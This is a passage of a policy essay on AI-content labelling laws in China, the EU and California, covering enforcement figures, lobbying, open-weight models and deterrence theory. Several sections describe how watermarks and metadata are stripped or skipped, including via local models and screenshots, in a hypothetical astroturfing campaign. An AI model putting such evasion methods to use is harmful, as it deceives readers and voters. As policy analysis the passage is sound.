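China offers the fullest test of the argument. Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), described the system in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Large platforms tested the scheme before it took effect. To limit the burden on platforms, officials chose metadata because many smaller sites could not have managed watermarks, and they required a file to record only the last platform that carried it. The rules provide for a "suspected" label where a platform finds signs of AI generation, but Yu writes that platforms have no obligation to detect AI content.

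By Yu's preliminary count, Doubao, DeepSeek and other major AI services added labels to more than 150 billion pieces of content in the first four months. They also gave users more than 1 billion labelled files. Over the same period, Douyin, Weibo and other social platforms put prominent notices on more than 220 million items, about 0.15% of the number labelled at the source. Much of the difference is harmless, since people never post most of what a chatbot tells them. Still, the 150 billion labels mainly show that providers can change their own products, and only the platforms' 220 million notices were labels that other people saw.

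The penalties are harder to interpret because the CAC usually counts missing labels together with other offences. In February 2026 it announced that it had acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, in what TechNode described as a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The violations included inventing incidents and impersonating public figures, which would be offences even with a label. If the removed items all came from the penalised accounts, they averaged about 40 per account, so the campaign seems to have caught prolific publishers more than people who forgot a label once.

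In March the CAC said that six platforms, including Douyin, Bilibili and Weibo, had added labels to more than 600,000 videos in a month, and had also removed over 37,000 videos and suspended over 3,400 accounts. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) notes that the removals covered staged marketing and invented drama as well as AI content. The added labels were probably just as mixed, since "AI-generated" is only one of six labels that China prescribes for short videos. The figures are still good evidence that large operators can be made to label, because the platforms labelled material already online in bulk without anyone having to prosecute the uploaders. But Yu's claim a month earlier that the main platforms had "largely complied" looks generous if six of them still had so many videos to correct.

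The clearest labelling case came in April, when the CAC penalised the video editor CapCut, the companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Dreamina for failing to label AI content properly. All three belong to ByteDance, which also owns Douyin. TechNode lists the measures as regulatory interviews, orders to correct the fault, formal warnings and stricter accountability for the staff responsible. China Daily says the individuals responsible were also punished. Neither report mentions a fine. The case shows that the regulator is willing to act against one of the country's largest technology companies, but also that the company was still breaking the rules almost eight months after they took effect.

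Later enforcement totals are larger but provide less evidence about labelling. In May the CAC reported that since January it had taken down more than 520,000 short videos and penalised over 68,000 accounts, in a drive that Yicai Global (2026) linked to fake, misleading and hard-to-verify content. A separate campaign against the misuse of AI began in April. *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), from the Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社), reports that the first stage dealt with over 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. By 2 September the second stage had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the targets of that stage as false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Missing labels are not on the list, so citing the 5.61 million removals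 as labelling enforcement would greatly overstate the record. The CAC did say that chatbot companies had tightened their labelling as part of the campaign.

The most informative recent case is a small one, which the CAC published on 15 September. A technology company in Sichuan offered AI chat and image generation through a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) explains that the company had left out both the visible and the hidden labels, and that the files its users exported had no visible label either. The company had also skipped a required security assessment. The regulator ordered the mini-program offline. An inspector could have found every labelling fault by using the product and opening a file.

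The CAC has since returned to pursuing wider offences. *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026), a China News Service (中新网) report of 6 November, describes a crackdown on using AI to impersonate public figures.

All of these totals come from the CAC, and the news reports repeat them without an outside check. There is also no count of all offenders, so the 13,421 penalised accounts could be most of them or very few. Only independent audits of the platforms could settle this.

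Identity registration makes it easier to punish individuals in China than in most other countries. The Cybersecurity Law requires platforms to verify the real identity of people who want to post, usually through a phone number registered to an identity document. A platform that suspends an account can therefore identify its owner, refuse that person another account and pass the name to the authorities, though the published figures do not show how often any of this happened. The EU and the United States have no such general rule, so an agency there could adopt identical labelling measures and still struggle to reach 13,421 account holders. Other governments could most easily repeat the cases against ByteDance's apps and the Sichuan company, which did not depend on registration because the regulator could see which company ran each product.

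### Who signed the European code

Europe has no comparable record yet, because Article 50 has applied for only four months and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. For now, the best evidence of how large companies will respond is which of them signed the voluntary code of practice.

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. The section for providers, on hidden marks and detection, had 103 signatories, and the section for deployers, on visible labels, had 219, so 56 signed both. Many signatories are small businesses, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the provider section, which matters more for the concentration argument than the total.

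Amazon, Apple, xAI, TikTok, Adobe, Midjourney and DeepSeek are not on the list. The Commission does not explain any absence, and a company may be missing without having refused to sign. Companies that have not signed may still mark their output. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency across platforms, which includes its watermark, SynthID. Of those five, only OpenAI had signed the code.

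The refusals that companies did explain concern the EU's 2025 code for developers of general-purpose AI models, not the labelling code. Meta rejected the 2025 code as a restriction on innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to Agence Europe, it called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. Those objections had little to do with labels, so they are weak evidence of why xAI has stayed out of the labelling code.

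Meta has changed its position and signed up to the European scheme for content transparency. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, concludes that the company must have decided the scheme was sensible. Self-interest would explain the signature equally well, because Meta has to mark its output whether or not it signs, and signing makes compliance easier to prove.

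Google signed after complaining at length. In a response to the second draft, published in the German parliament's lobbying register, it wrote that many provisions lacked a clear legal basis in the AI Act and were disproportionate or uncertain. Its July announcement was still openly critical in places (PPC Land, 2026). Either Google gave way because the duty was coming regardless, or the drafters had removed enough of what it disliked. The signature alone is not enough to tell which, and it supports the concentration argument only in the first case.

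The European Commission says signatories can rely on the code in every member state, whereas different national authorities will each assess the methods of a company that hasn't signed. Such a company may also have to compare its methods with the code's point by point, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The AI Office's powers are limited, but they cover ChatGPT and Gemini because OpenAI and Google supply both the model and the system built on it. A single office can therefore investigate some of the most widely used products. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model will usually answer to a national authority.

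It is less clear whether these authorities have adequate tests. Experts quoted in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. If each provider uses a different mark, an authority needs a different test for each, which is manageable for six large companies but much harder for several hundred small ones.

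### Companies that help to write the rules

Critics reply that companies large enough to be easy targets for enforcement can also get the law changed before it passes. They can cite the American chatbot bills as evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 such bills in 34 states early in 2026 (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June.

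Technology companies had a large part in drafting many AI chatbot laws. OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), an NPR investigation by Katie McQue, found that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the most popular chatbots. Many of the bills follow California's SB 243, which consumer advocates already considered industry-friendly.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a new Oregon law. Five of the six added an exemption for chatbots housed within another service. An assistant built into a search engine or a messaging app might then not have to remind users that it is not human, while a small company's stand-alone chatbot would have to. Transformer names Meta and Google as possible beneficiaries. The most restrictive bills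 also left enforcement to the state attorney general alone, and Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, pointed out that those offices often lack the staff and have to ask for money.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Four of the six states had passed some chatbot law by June, though the wording may have differed from the March text.

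California saw similar pressure a year earlier. Lobbying disclosures reviewed by Tech Policy Press show that four industry groups spent roughly half a million dollars lobbying the state legislature in the first half of 2025, while SB 243 and a stricter bill on children's chatbots were pending. The money also covered many other bills, so the amount spent on these two is unknown. Governing reported that SB 243 became considerably narrower in the legislature and lost supporters as a result.

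In the industry's defence, Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been consistent about what it wanted. The Chamber also had objections of its own, arguing that the Hawaii bill's wording on minors could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about what users do. Regulators can also benefit from technical advice, since a rule that engineers cannot carry out would not get anything labelled. By Yu's account, China's rules were practical partly because the platforms had tested them.

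Legislators can also reverse exemptions, as California did in September 2026 with most of those in its AI Transparency Act. Companies have little reason to lobby for exemptions from laws they expect to ignore, so the lobbying supports the claim that large operators can be made to label. But it casts doubt on whether legislators will choose to make them do it, especially where the product is popular.

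### The cost to smaller competitors

Some costs of marking content hardly depend on the number of users, such as building the marking step, running a verification tool and paying lawyers. If these came to $500,000 a year, a service with a million users would pay 50 cents per user, and a service with a billion users would pay 0.05 cents. A law aimed at the largest companies can therefore protect them from competition, particularly once a legislature removes the size threshold, as California did.

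In the Chinese cases, ByteDance's apps got warnings and orders to correct their faults, while the small company in Sichuan had to take its product offline. The two cases are not a fair test of whether regulators treat large operators more leniently, because the Sichuan company had also skipped its security assessment. HexCode concludes from the same cases that a company building its service on another firm's model cannot assume that the model's developer has met every legal duty, which leaves small firms with compliance work of their own.

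Cheap methods and shared tools reduce the burden on small providers. China chose metadata for this reason, and California lets a provider use a third party's verification tool. About half of the European code's signatories in July were small or recent companies, so the burden has evidently not deterred all of them. But if small providers save money by using a watermark that Google controls, they will depend on a competitor.

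### Signing up and complying

A company can be legally required to label, and even promise publicly to do so, without labelling much. ByteDance had every resource that the concentration argument lists, and the CAC still found labels missing in three of its apps. The case also shows how enforcement is supposed to work when a large company falls short. The CAC found the fault in the apps themselves, named ByteDance and ordered a correction, and it can check the apps again next month.

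Requiring large operators to label only works if somebody keeps checking. A redesign can remove a label, or a new export button can leave out the metadata, and the company may not notice because users seldom complain about a missing label. A large operator is also likely to do what the inspector measures. If inspectors count marks in newly generated files, the company will mark those files, whether or not the marks survive an upload to a social network. An agency that wants readers to see labels has to test posts as they appear on the platform. That means inspecting both the company that runs the generator and the one that runs the platform, and deciding which of them lost the mark.

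## The case that small and local deployments cannot be policed

Regulators know where to find Gemini or Douyin if they want to test them, but they have no list of the people who run language models on their own computers. Sceptics of labelling laws argue that these people can ignore the rules at almost no risk, and that they include many of the people the laws were meant to stop.

### From a downloaded model to an unlabelled post

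Suppose a man wants voters to reject a ballot measure to fund a bus depot. He downloads an open-weight model and asks it for two hundred short comments in the voices of worried residents. The model runs on his own computer, so no company receives or logs the request, or sees the answer. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, counts this among the advantages of open software, because people can use it without sending their data to a central provider or asking its permission. A clinic with confidential records has good reason to want that privacy, but a developer can't publish a model that offers it to the clinic without also offering it to him.

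The main hardware requirement for running a model is memory. Users commonly compress a model until each parameter takes up half a byte. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has, and one with 20 billion needs about 10. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model with roughly 20 billion parameters that it designed to run on machines with 16 gigabytes. The biggest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more and need some 500 gigabytes, so most people who want one rent a server. The server company then has a billing record, but it does not normally read what its customers' programs write.

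Writing a forty-word complaint about traffic doesn't require the largest model. Most participants in the study by Radivojevic and colleagues failed to tell a bot's posts from human ones, and downloadable models have improved since then. Speed is not much of an obstacle either. At 20 tokens a second, a laptop writes a 60-token comment in three seconds and two hundred of them in ten minutes. The number of believable accounts will limit the person posting them long before the supply of text does.

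Someone who runs a model on their own computer can run it without a watermark. The standard method for text adds the watermark through the software that runs the model, not through the model's parameters, so software without that step produces unmarked text. The published code for the image generator Stable Diffusion included a watermarking step, but users could disable it by changing a single line. Researchers have also trained watermarks into a model's parameters, but further training on ordinary text can erase them.

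The man then pastes the comments into ordinary social media accounts. They arrive as plain text without metadata, and most are too short for a detector to prove that a machine wrote them. If he lives in the EU and has no professional interest in the depot, the personal-use exemption means he does not have to add a visible label. If he lives outside the country whose voters he is addressing, its authorities would need foreign help to collect a modest fine, and they are unlikely to request that help.

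Most of this argument is hard to dispute. The last step is the weakest, because the comments have to be posted on a platform whose operator can see the accounts.

### Who leaves the regulated services

The selection argument is that evasion by even a few hobbyists can matter, because they are not a random sample of users. Someone writing fifty fake customer reviews has a reason to avoid a service that puts a hidden mark in its output, while someone who wants help with a cover letter does not.

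Suppose people publish a million machine-made posts a day, of which 20,000 are meant to deceive. Local models produce 5% of the honest posts and 60% of the deceptive ones, all unmarked, and large providers produce and mark the rest. A regulator would find marks on 939,000 posts, or about 94%, and could conclude that the law was working even though 12,000 of the 20,000 deceptive posts had no mark. These figures are invented, but the overall rate will overstate the share of deceptive posts that are marked whenever deceivers are much more likely than other people to use local models.

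Sexual deepfakes offer some evidence that people do switch to tools built on open-source models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2026 analysis of SB 1000 describes how developers used such models to build websites and phone apps that turn photographs of real, clothed people into nude images. People visited these kinds of sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024, according to a lawsuit that the San Francisco City Attorney brought against some of the operators. Users needed no technical skill, because the developers had already set up the model and all that remained was to upload a photo.

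However, mainstream image generators generally refuse to make such pictures at all, which is a much stronger reason to go elsewhere than a hidden mark. A deceiver who only wants to remove the mark may find it easier to stay with a large provider and screenshot the picture or rewrite a few sentences of the text. The selection argument is therefore more convincing about who will evade the mark than about how many people will switch to local models to do it.

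### What AB 3211 would have done

One response is to extend the duty to everybody. In 2024 California's legislature considered AB 3211, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that would have applied to generative AI systems of any size. Its definition of a provider, which Fábrega and colleagues quote, covered any "organization or individual" that created or substantially modified a system available to Californians, whether or not users paid for it. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously, but it never became law.

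The best-argued criticism came from Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. In *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, he pointed out that a graduate student with a small model for predicting DNA sequences would have had the same duties as a trillion-dollar company. DNA is a kind of text, and the usual way to watermark text is to change some of the choices the model makes. Such changes go unnoticed in an essay but could alter the organism if made in a genome.

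The bill also required watermarks to be as hard to remove as the state of the art allowed, so a provider could have fallen out of compliance whenever somebody invented a better method. Each provider would have had to keep a searchable online database with a digital fingerprint of every potentially deceptive item its system produced. This would have been impossible for the developer of an open-weight model, who never sees what other people's copies produce. The bill would also have barred hosting sites from offering systems without the required watermark. Ball thought this might force Hugging Face, a leading model-sharing site, to take down most of its generative models.

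A deceiver would have had a much easier time. As Ball noted, anyone can remove a picture's metadata by taking a screenshot, and ordinary editing can damage a text watermark. Ball went too far in arguing that platforms would then label the stripped picture as authentic and that the bill would therefore help people who deceive. By Ball's own account, platforms would have had a separate category for content with no watermark, such as the screenshot. But the bill would still have made the student build a watermark and a database that a deceiver could bypass in seconds.

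Ball supported laws that make chatbots identify themselves. But Ball objected that AB 3211 also required users to confirm, before each conversation, that they knew they were dealing with a machine, even when they were only asking Siri a question.

California has since enacted several parts of the failed bill. Wicks's AB 853 revived the rule for hosting sites, and SB 1000 removed the size threshold for providers. The legislature left out the database and the confirmation, and it limited the marking duty to images, video and audio where marking is technically feasible. The student's DNA model is therefore not covered. Without the size threshold, however, a student who publishes an image generator now has the same basic marking duty as Google.

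The committee's analysis warned the legislature that the marks were weak. It describes watermarking as a technology in its infancy, says common screenshot tools can remove a mark relatively easily, and adds that it is far less clear how to watermark text. The analysis listed no registered opposition to the bill. One supporter, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, welcomed the removal of the threshold because it made all creators of generative systems responsible for a working mark. That is a reasonable aim for creators who want to comply, but it doesn't prevent someone running a model on their own laptop from switching the mark off.

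### Making hosting sites and app stores responsible

A more promising reply is that the law can target the sites where people get their models. A few well-known sites distribute a large share of open-weight models, and regulators can find and penalise them more easily than individual users. From 1 January 2027, California will forbid hosting sites from knowingly offering systems that don't place the required marks. If the sites respond by carrying only software that adds marks by default, most people who download it will probably leave that setting on.

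The rule has no effect on written posts, though, because it refers back to the duty to mark images, video and audio. A site can go on hosting language models that don't mark their output. The man with the bus depot could download his model in California next year, just as he did this year.

The word "knowingly" limits the rule further. In AGORA's text of the statute, a hosting site breaks the rule only if it knows that a system lacks the marks, whereas National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) gives a broader version, in which sites must ensure that every system they offer carries a compliant hidden disclosure. Sites that test every model will know much more about which ones fail than sites that test none, which may learn only from complaints. The state would do better to test systems itself and send sites a list of those that fail, which would make it hard for sites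 to claim they didn't know.

Removing a model from a site also leaves every downloaded copy working. This problem was behind a dispute over licences in June 2026, when the software-hosting site GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in objecting to a draft of SB 1000. The draft required providers to end the licence of anyone who modified a system so that it no longer complied. The coalition argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that people build on shared code because they can rely on this. It preferred the EU's code of practice, under which a developer can simply inform downstream users of best practice.

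In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy that the objection misread the licences. Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add further terms, and the GPL, the best-known licence that requires modified versions to stay open, ends automatically for anyone who breaks it. Kühn also observed that the coalition had named no system whose distribution the law would prevent. Kühn's legal argument is the stronger one for future releases, but a new term would not normally bind people who already had copies without it.

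The legislature compromised by letting providers send a notice instead of ending the licence. Under the enacted text published by CalMatters, the provider must report the licensee to the Attorney General if the licensee doesn't confirm by the deadline that it has repaired or withdrawn the system. But someone who downloads a model anonymously will never get the notice, and even validly ending a licence doesn't delete the file from a hard drive.

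Slater proposes that legal duties should follow a person's actual knowledge and control. California took a similar approach in its law on age checks. The original version required every operating system to ask for a user's age, which volunteers who maintain versions of Linux had no practical way to do. Legislators then exempted those who distribute systems under licences that let people copy, redistribute and modify them. Slater's principle is fair to developers, who should not have to answer for what strangers do with their code. With local models, however, the user has the knowledge and control, and the user is the person an agency is least able to find.

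China places a similar duty on app stores. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright summarised the draft measures as requiring a store to verify that an app's labelling function works before listing it, and the final measures also make stores check labelling material. A store can test an app much as an inspector would, and can refuse to list it without proving that anybody meant to deceive. But a check before listing can miss a later change, and a laptop user can install a model without using an app store. The draft also excluded organisations that do not offer their services to the public in mainland China, so it was not aimed at models run for private use.

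### Labelling on arrival

A platform can label a post without knowing where the model ran. If a locally generated picture still has its provenance metadata, the platform can read it and display a notice, as the largest platforms in California must do from 2027. But someone running a model on a laptop to evade the rules will have left the metadata out. The platform then has to judge whether the unmarked post is machine-generated. China's rules provide for this with a "suspected" label, while California's do not require it.

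Platforms have better evidence about accounts than about text. If two hundred comments come from five accounts that one person opened on the same afternoon, the platform can see the pattern without deciding who wrote them. It can slow the accounts down, ask the owner for a phone number or label the accounts as automated. The man is short of accounts, so these measures would hurt him more than any rule about marking text.

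Platform detection works much less well against someone who posts by hand from one long-standing account. A person who uses a local model to write three comments a day looks like any other opinionated resident, and rules strict enough to catch him would also catch a great many real residents. Platforms can therefore make mass deception harder, but they can't do much about a patient individual. California's duty also covers only large platforms, so it leaves out a local newspaper's comment section.

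### Ordinary users and the convenient service

Supporters of the laws can also reply that most people will never run a local model. Hosted chatbots are free or cheap, work on a phone and need no setup, so most machine-made content will come from companies the law can reach. In the invented example above, 8,000 deceptive posts came from such companies. Marks could expose at least some of them, because a deceiver may not bother to remove the mark or may not know it exists.

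This reply is good if the law aims to tell readers how much of what they see comes from machines, but weaker if it aims to prevent deception, because a single item can do much of the harm. The large services also may not stay easier to use than downloaded models. The sites that make fake nudes show how quickly a developer can turn a downloaded model into something anyone can use, although a public website also gives the authorities someone to sue.

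### The New Hampshire robocall

Investigators sometimes catch small operators. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their vote for November. The political consultant Steve Kramer had arranged the call in a few days. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how he did it.

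On the Friday, Kramer asked a company called Voice Broadcasting to send out a recorded message. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to a street magician, who made two recordings with software from ElevenLabs, a commercial voice service, and sent them back at 10:13. The recordings cost $150. On the Sunday, Kramer told Voice Broadcasting to display the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party as the caller ID. By 7:12 that evening the company had placed 9,581 calls.

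The false number didn't hide Kramer for long, because phone companies know who passes calls to them. An industry group that traces illegal robocalls found that Lingo Telecom was the first carrier for several of the calls. Lingo named Life Corp. as its customer, Life Corp. named Voice Broadcasting, and Voice Broadcasting had been working for Kramer. The tracing group answered the FCC's subpoena ten days after the calls, and Life Corp. answered a week later. Investigators interviewed Kramer on 29 February, and he admitted writing the script.

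The carriers' records led to Kramer without anyone having to prove that a machine had made the voice. They would have led to him even if the magician had used a downloaded voice model instead of ElevenLabs. The magician's choice of a commercial service gives some support to the argument from convenience, though in January 2024 no labelling law gave him a reason to avoid one.

Punishing Kramer was much harder. In May 2024 the FCC proposed a $6 million fine, its first involving generative AI according to Fortune (2024), and Kramer also faced more than two dozen criminal charges. The FCC sought another $2 million from Lingo, which agreed in August to pay $1 million, WBUR (2024) reported. Kramer never gave a substantive answer to the proposed fine, and the FCC imposed it in full in September, at about $626 a call. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned anyone planning similar calls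 that "we will find you and you will pay", as quoted in NEPM's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* (2024).

The FCC had found Kramer, but he did not pay. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every criminal charge (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Kramer had argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it only a straw poll. In November a federal judge ordered Kramer, who had not appeared in court, to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who had sued, and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he had refused to pay the FCC and had told reporters he would not pay the voters either.

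The case shows that investigators can trace a small operator, but Kramer was unusually easy to trace. He used a telephone network with a system for tracing calls, hired a company that kept his emails, and by his own account wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Investigating one evening of calls also involved the FCC, the New Hampshire Attorney General, the US Department of Justice and a task force of state attorneys general. Authorities could not put that much effort into every suspicious post about a local issue such as a bus depot.

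The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller's number with intent to defraud and cause harm, not for omitting an AI label. Falsifying the number would have been illegal even if he had hired a human impressionist. Older laws against fraud and impersonation may be more useful than labelling laws against someone like Kramer, because they apply to the deception itself.

### An email from a personal agent

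In the cases so far, a large provider could be made to label its output, but a private user could avoid labelling. A personal agent involves both a large provider and a private user. Suppose Anna wants her deposit back from her former landlord. She connects an agent from a large AI company to her email account and tells it to get the money. The agent writes to the landlord from Anna's address, reads his replies and argues with him for a week, while he thinks he is dealing with Anna.

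*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act has no separate category for agents, but that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. In early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission's July guidelines partly fill this gap by stating that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for.

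Under Article 50, the company that provides the agent would therefore have to design it to tell the landlord that it is an AI. The exception for cases where this is obvious wouldn't apply, since the messages carry Anna's name and address. The company would also have to put a machine-readable mark in the text, unless the messages were very short, but the landlord's email program is unlikely to check for one. Anna would have no duty to tell the landlord or label the messages, because she is using the agent for a private purpose and the duty to label text applies only to text published to inform the public.

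The answer changes if Anna reads each draft and presses "send". A person is then sending the message, so the duty to disclose an interaction with AI no longer seems to apply, even if she never changes a word. It is less clear whether the duty applies if she approves forty drafts at once without reading them. The answer also changes if Anna builds the agent herself from a downloaded model. She is then arguably the provider, so the duty falls on her, a tenant with a laptop, rather than on one of the world's largest companies. An inspector can test the company's agent by opening an account and having it write to a test address, but has no way to test Anna's.

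Californian law probably would not require anyone to label the emails to the landlord. The BOT Act applies to accounts whose activity is all or substantially all automated, and Anna's contains years of messages she wrote herself. The Act is also about public-facing websites and apps, so it fits a private email exchange poorly, and Anna is not selling anything or seeking a vote. If the Act did apply, the duty to label would be Anna's, not the company's. The California AI Transparency Act does not cover text. If the agent attached a generated picture, the company would have to put a hidden mark in the picture, but the email would not need one.

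Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that a state law taking effect in 2027 will require large businesses to disclose their AI chatbots. On that description, if Anna's landlord were a large letting company with a chatbot, the company would have to tell Anna she was talking to a machine, but her agent could keep writing as Anna.

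## The case that an unenforceable law still changes behaviour

Some defenders of labelling laws argue that such a law can change what companies build and what customers expect even if prosecutors rarely use it. They accept that no inspector can test an agent someone built at home, and that its builder is unlikely to be fined for an unlabelled email, but they reply that people obey many laws without expecting to be caught.

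### What the threat of a fine is worth

In the simplest model of deterrence, an operator adds a label if doing so costs less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A violation of the BOT Act can cost $2,500, so if prosecutors catch one unlabelled post in 1,000, the expected penalty is $2.50 a post.

The cost of a label includes the business an operator loses once readers know a machine wrote the post. The mattress company that posts as fifty satisfied customers would lose nearly all the business those posts bring in, since few people trust a review from a declared bot. If each fake review earns the company $20, prosecutors would have to catch one in 125 to make the fakes unprofitable, or the legislature would have to raise the penalty to $20,000.

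An honest shop might leave out the label too. Suppose a wider law with the same penalty covered its sales chatbot, and the label made one customer in 20 leave. If a customer is worth $60 on average, the label costs the shop $3 a conversation, which is more than the $2.50 threat.

Posting in bulk raises the company's earnings and possible penalties together, but it also makes the company easier to catch. With 5,000 fake reviews, the mattress company would earn $100,000 and risk $12.5 million in penalties. At a 1-in-1,000 chance of being caught, the expected penalty is only $12,500. If the chance rises to 1 in 100, the expected penalty is $125,000, which is more than the company would earn.

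Prosecutors have little reason to pursue small cases. In 2025 the California Senate's Appropriations Committee estimated the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500. The bill it was examining, AB 410, set a penalty of $1,000 per violation, so a prosecutor would have had to prove 11 violations to cover the cost of one day in court.

If fear of penalties were the only motive, few operators would therefore label their posts, except those who lose almost nothing by labelling or who post so much that somebody notices. But people also obey laws for other reasons, and Rasmusen (2015), reviewing two books on the subject in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, doubts that penalties are even the typical motive.

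### Changing what people approve of

Legal scholars use the term "expressive effect" for a change in behaviour that a law causes apart from its penalties. *On the Expressive Function of Law* (Sunstein, 1996) examines laws as statements of values that legislators can use to change social norms, the shared attitudes that lead people to approve or disapprove of conduct. Once a norm changes, customers and colleagues do much of the enforcing.

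A marketing manager at the mattress company might present the fifty fake customers as a clever campaign. If the law forbids undisclosed bots, a colleague can object that the plan is illegal, even without knowing how likely prosecution is. The company also needs someone to write the software and someone to approve the budget, and either may refuse. A man who runs a model alone on his laptop doesn't face these obstacles, because he has no colleagues.

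Public disapproval can also change behaviour before there is a law. In January 2025 critics attacked Meta over Liv, an AI character on Facebook that presented itself as a Black queer mother of two. The youth group that sponsored AB 410 wrote, in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that Meta removed its invented personas after a backlash. Meta had a reputation to protect, and its critics knew it was responsible for the personas.

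Sunstein cautions that legislators should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. By that standard, a disclosure law that expresses a good principle must also improve how people behave, or at least not make things worse.

### Giving people a rule to coordinate on

People sometimes follow a rule because they expect others to follow it. *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) begins with drivers who have no custom about which side of the road to use. If the government announces "drive on the right", drivers will probably do so even without a penalty, because each expects the others to and nobody wants a crash. The announcement creates a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussion.

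Companies that are willing to label also need to agree on how to do it. If one bank discloses its chatbot in the first message and another does so at the foot of the page, customers don't know where to look. Makers of AI systems likewise need to agree on marks that other companies' software can read. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) quotes the chairs of the group that drafted the marking rules in the EU's code of practice, who credit California's Act with an "instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate those rules. Becker is promoting his own law, but the chairs' statement is good evidence that one legislature's text helped to shape a standard elsewhere before anyone had enforced either.

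A law can also settle what counts as AI-generated. McAdams imagines a government putting green poles along one of two roads that cross. The poles carry no message, but they let drivers develop a habit of yielding on one road and not the other. A legal definition could similarly help platforms settle on the same definition. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms and found that only nine defined AI-generated content. TikTok's definition covered any image, video or audio that AI had generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv's covered only works produced entirely or mostly by AI. An artist who used AI for the background of a drawing might therefore need a label on one site and not on the other.

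### When one side has to give way

Coordination is harder when people want different things. McAdams describes an airport waiting area where smokers smoke and nonsmokers put up with it. Each side wants its way but also wants to avoid a confrontation. If one person insists and the other yields, the first scores 2 and the second scores 0. If both yield, each scores 1, and if both insist, each scores −2.

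Suppose a nonsmoker thinks a smoker will give way with probability p. Objecting is then worth 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2, and keeping quiet is worth p. Objecting makes sense only if p is greater than two-thirds.

Now the airport marks a few seats as no-smoking but sets no penalty. Nonsmokers gather there, and if the seats are far from the gate, most smokers sit elsewhere anyway. People see almost no smoking in the marked area and start to expect that anyone who lit up there would stop if asked. Compliance is still fragile at this stage, because in a crowded terminal smokers would take the marked seats and smoke in them. Once people put the chance that a smoker would stop above two-thirds, they begin to object, and smokers learn to comply. The authorities can then enlarge the area.

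Disclosure by company chatbots could spread in much the same way. A customer who expects a straight answer is more likely to ask whether she is talking to a person, and to complain if the answer is evasive. Legislators could start with help desks, where many companies already disclose, and extend the duty later.

The comparison with smoking bans fails for anonymous posts because nonsmokers can see when somebody is breaking the rule, but most readers of a forty-word post about a ballot measure can't tell whether a machine wrote it. They don't know to object, so the operator never faces the social pressure that makes smokers comply.

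McAdams does not claim that this effect is stronger than the effect of penalties, and calls it "entirely an empirical question" whether people follow the new rule or the old habit. In one laboratory test, reported in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003), players with conflicting interests tended to reach whichever outcome a third party's message had highlighted.

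### Learning what other people think

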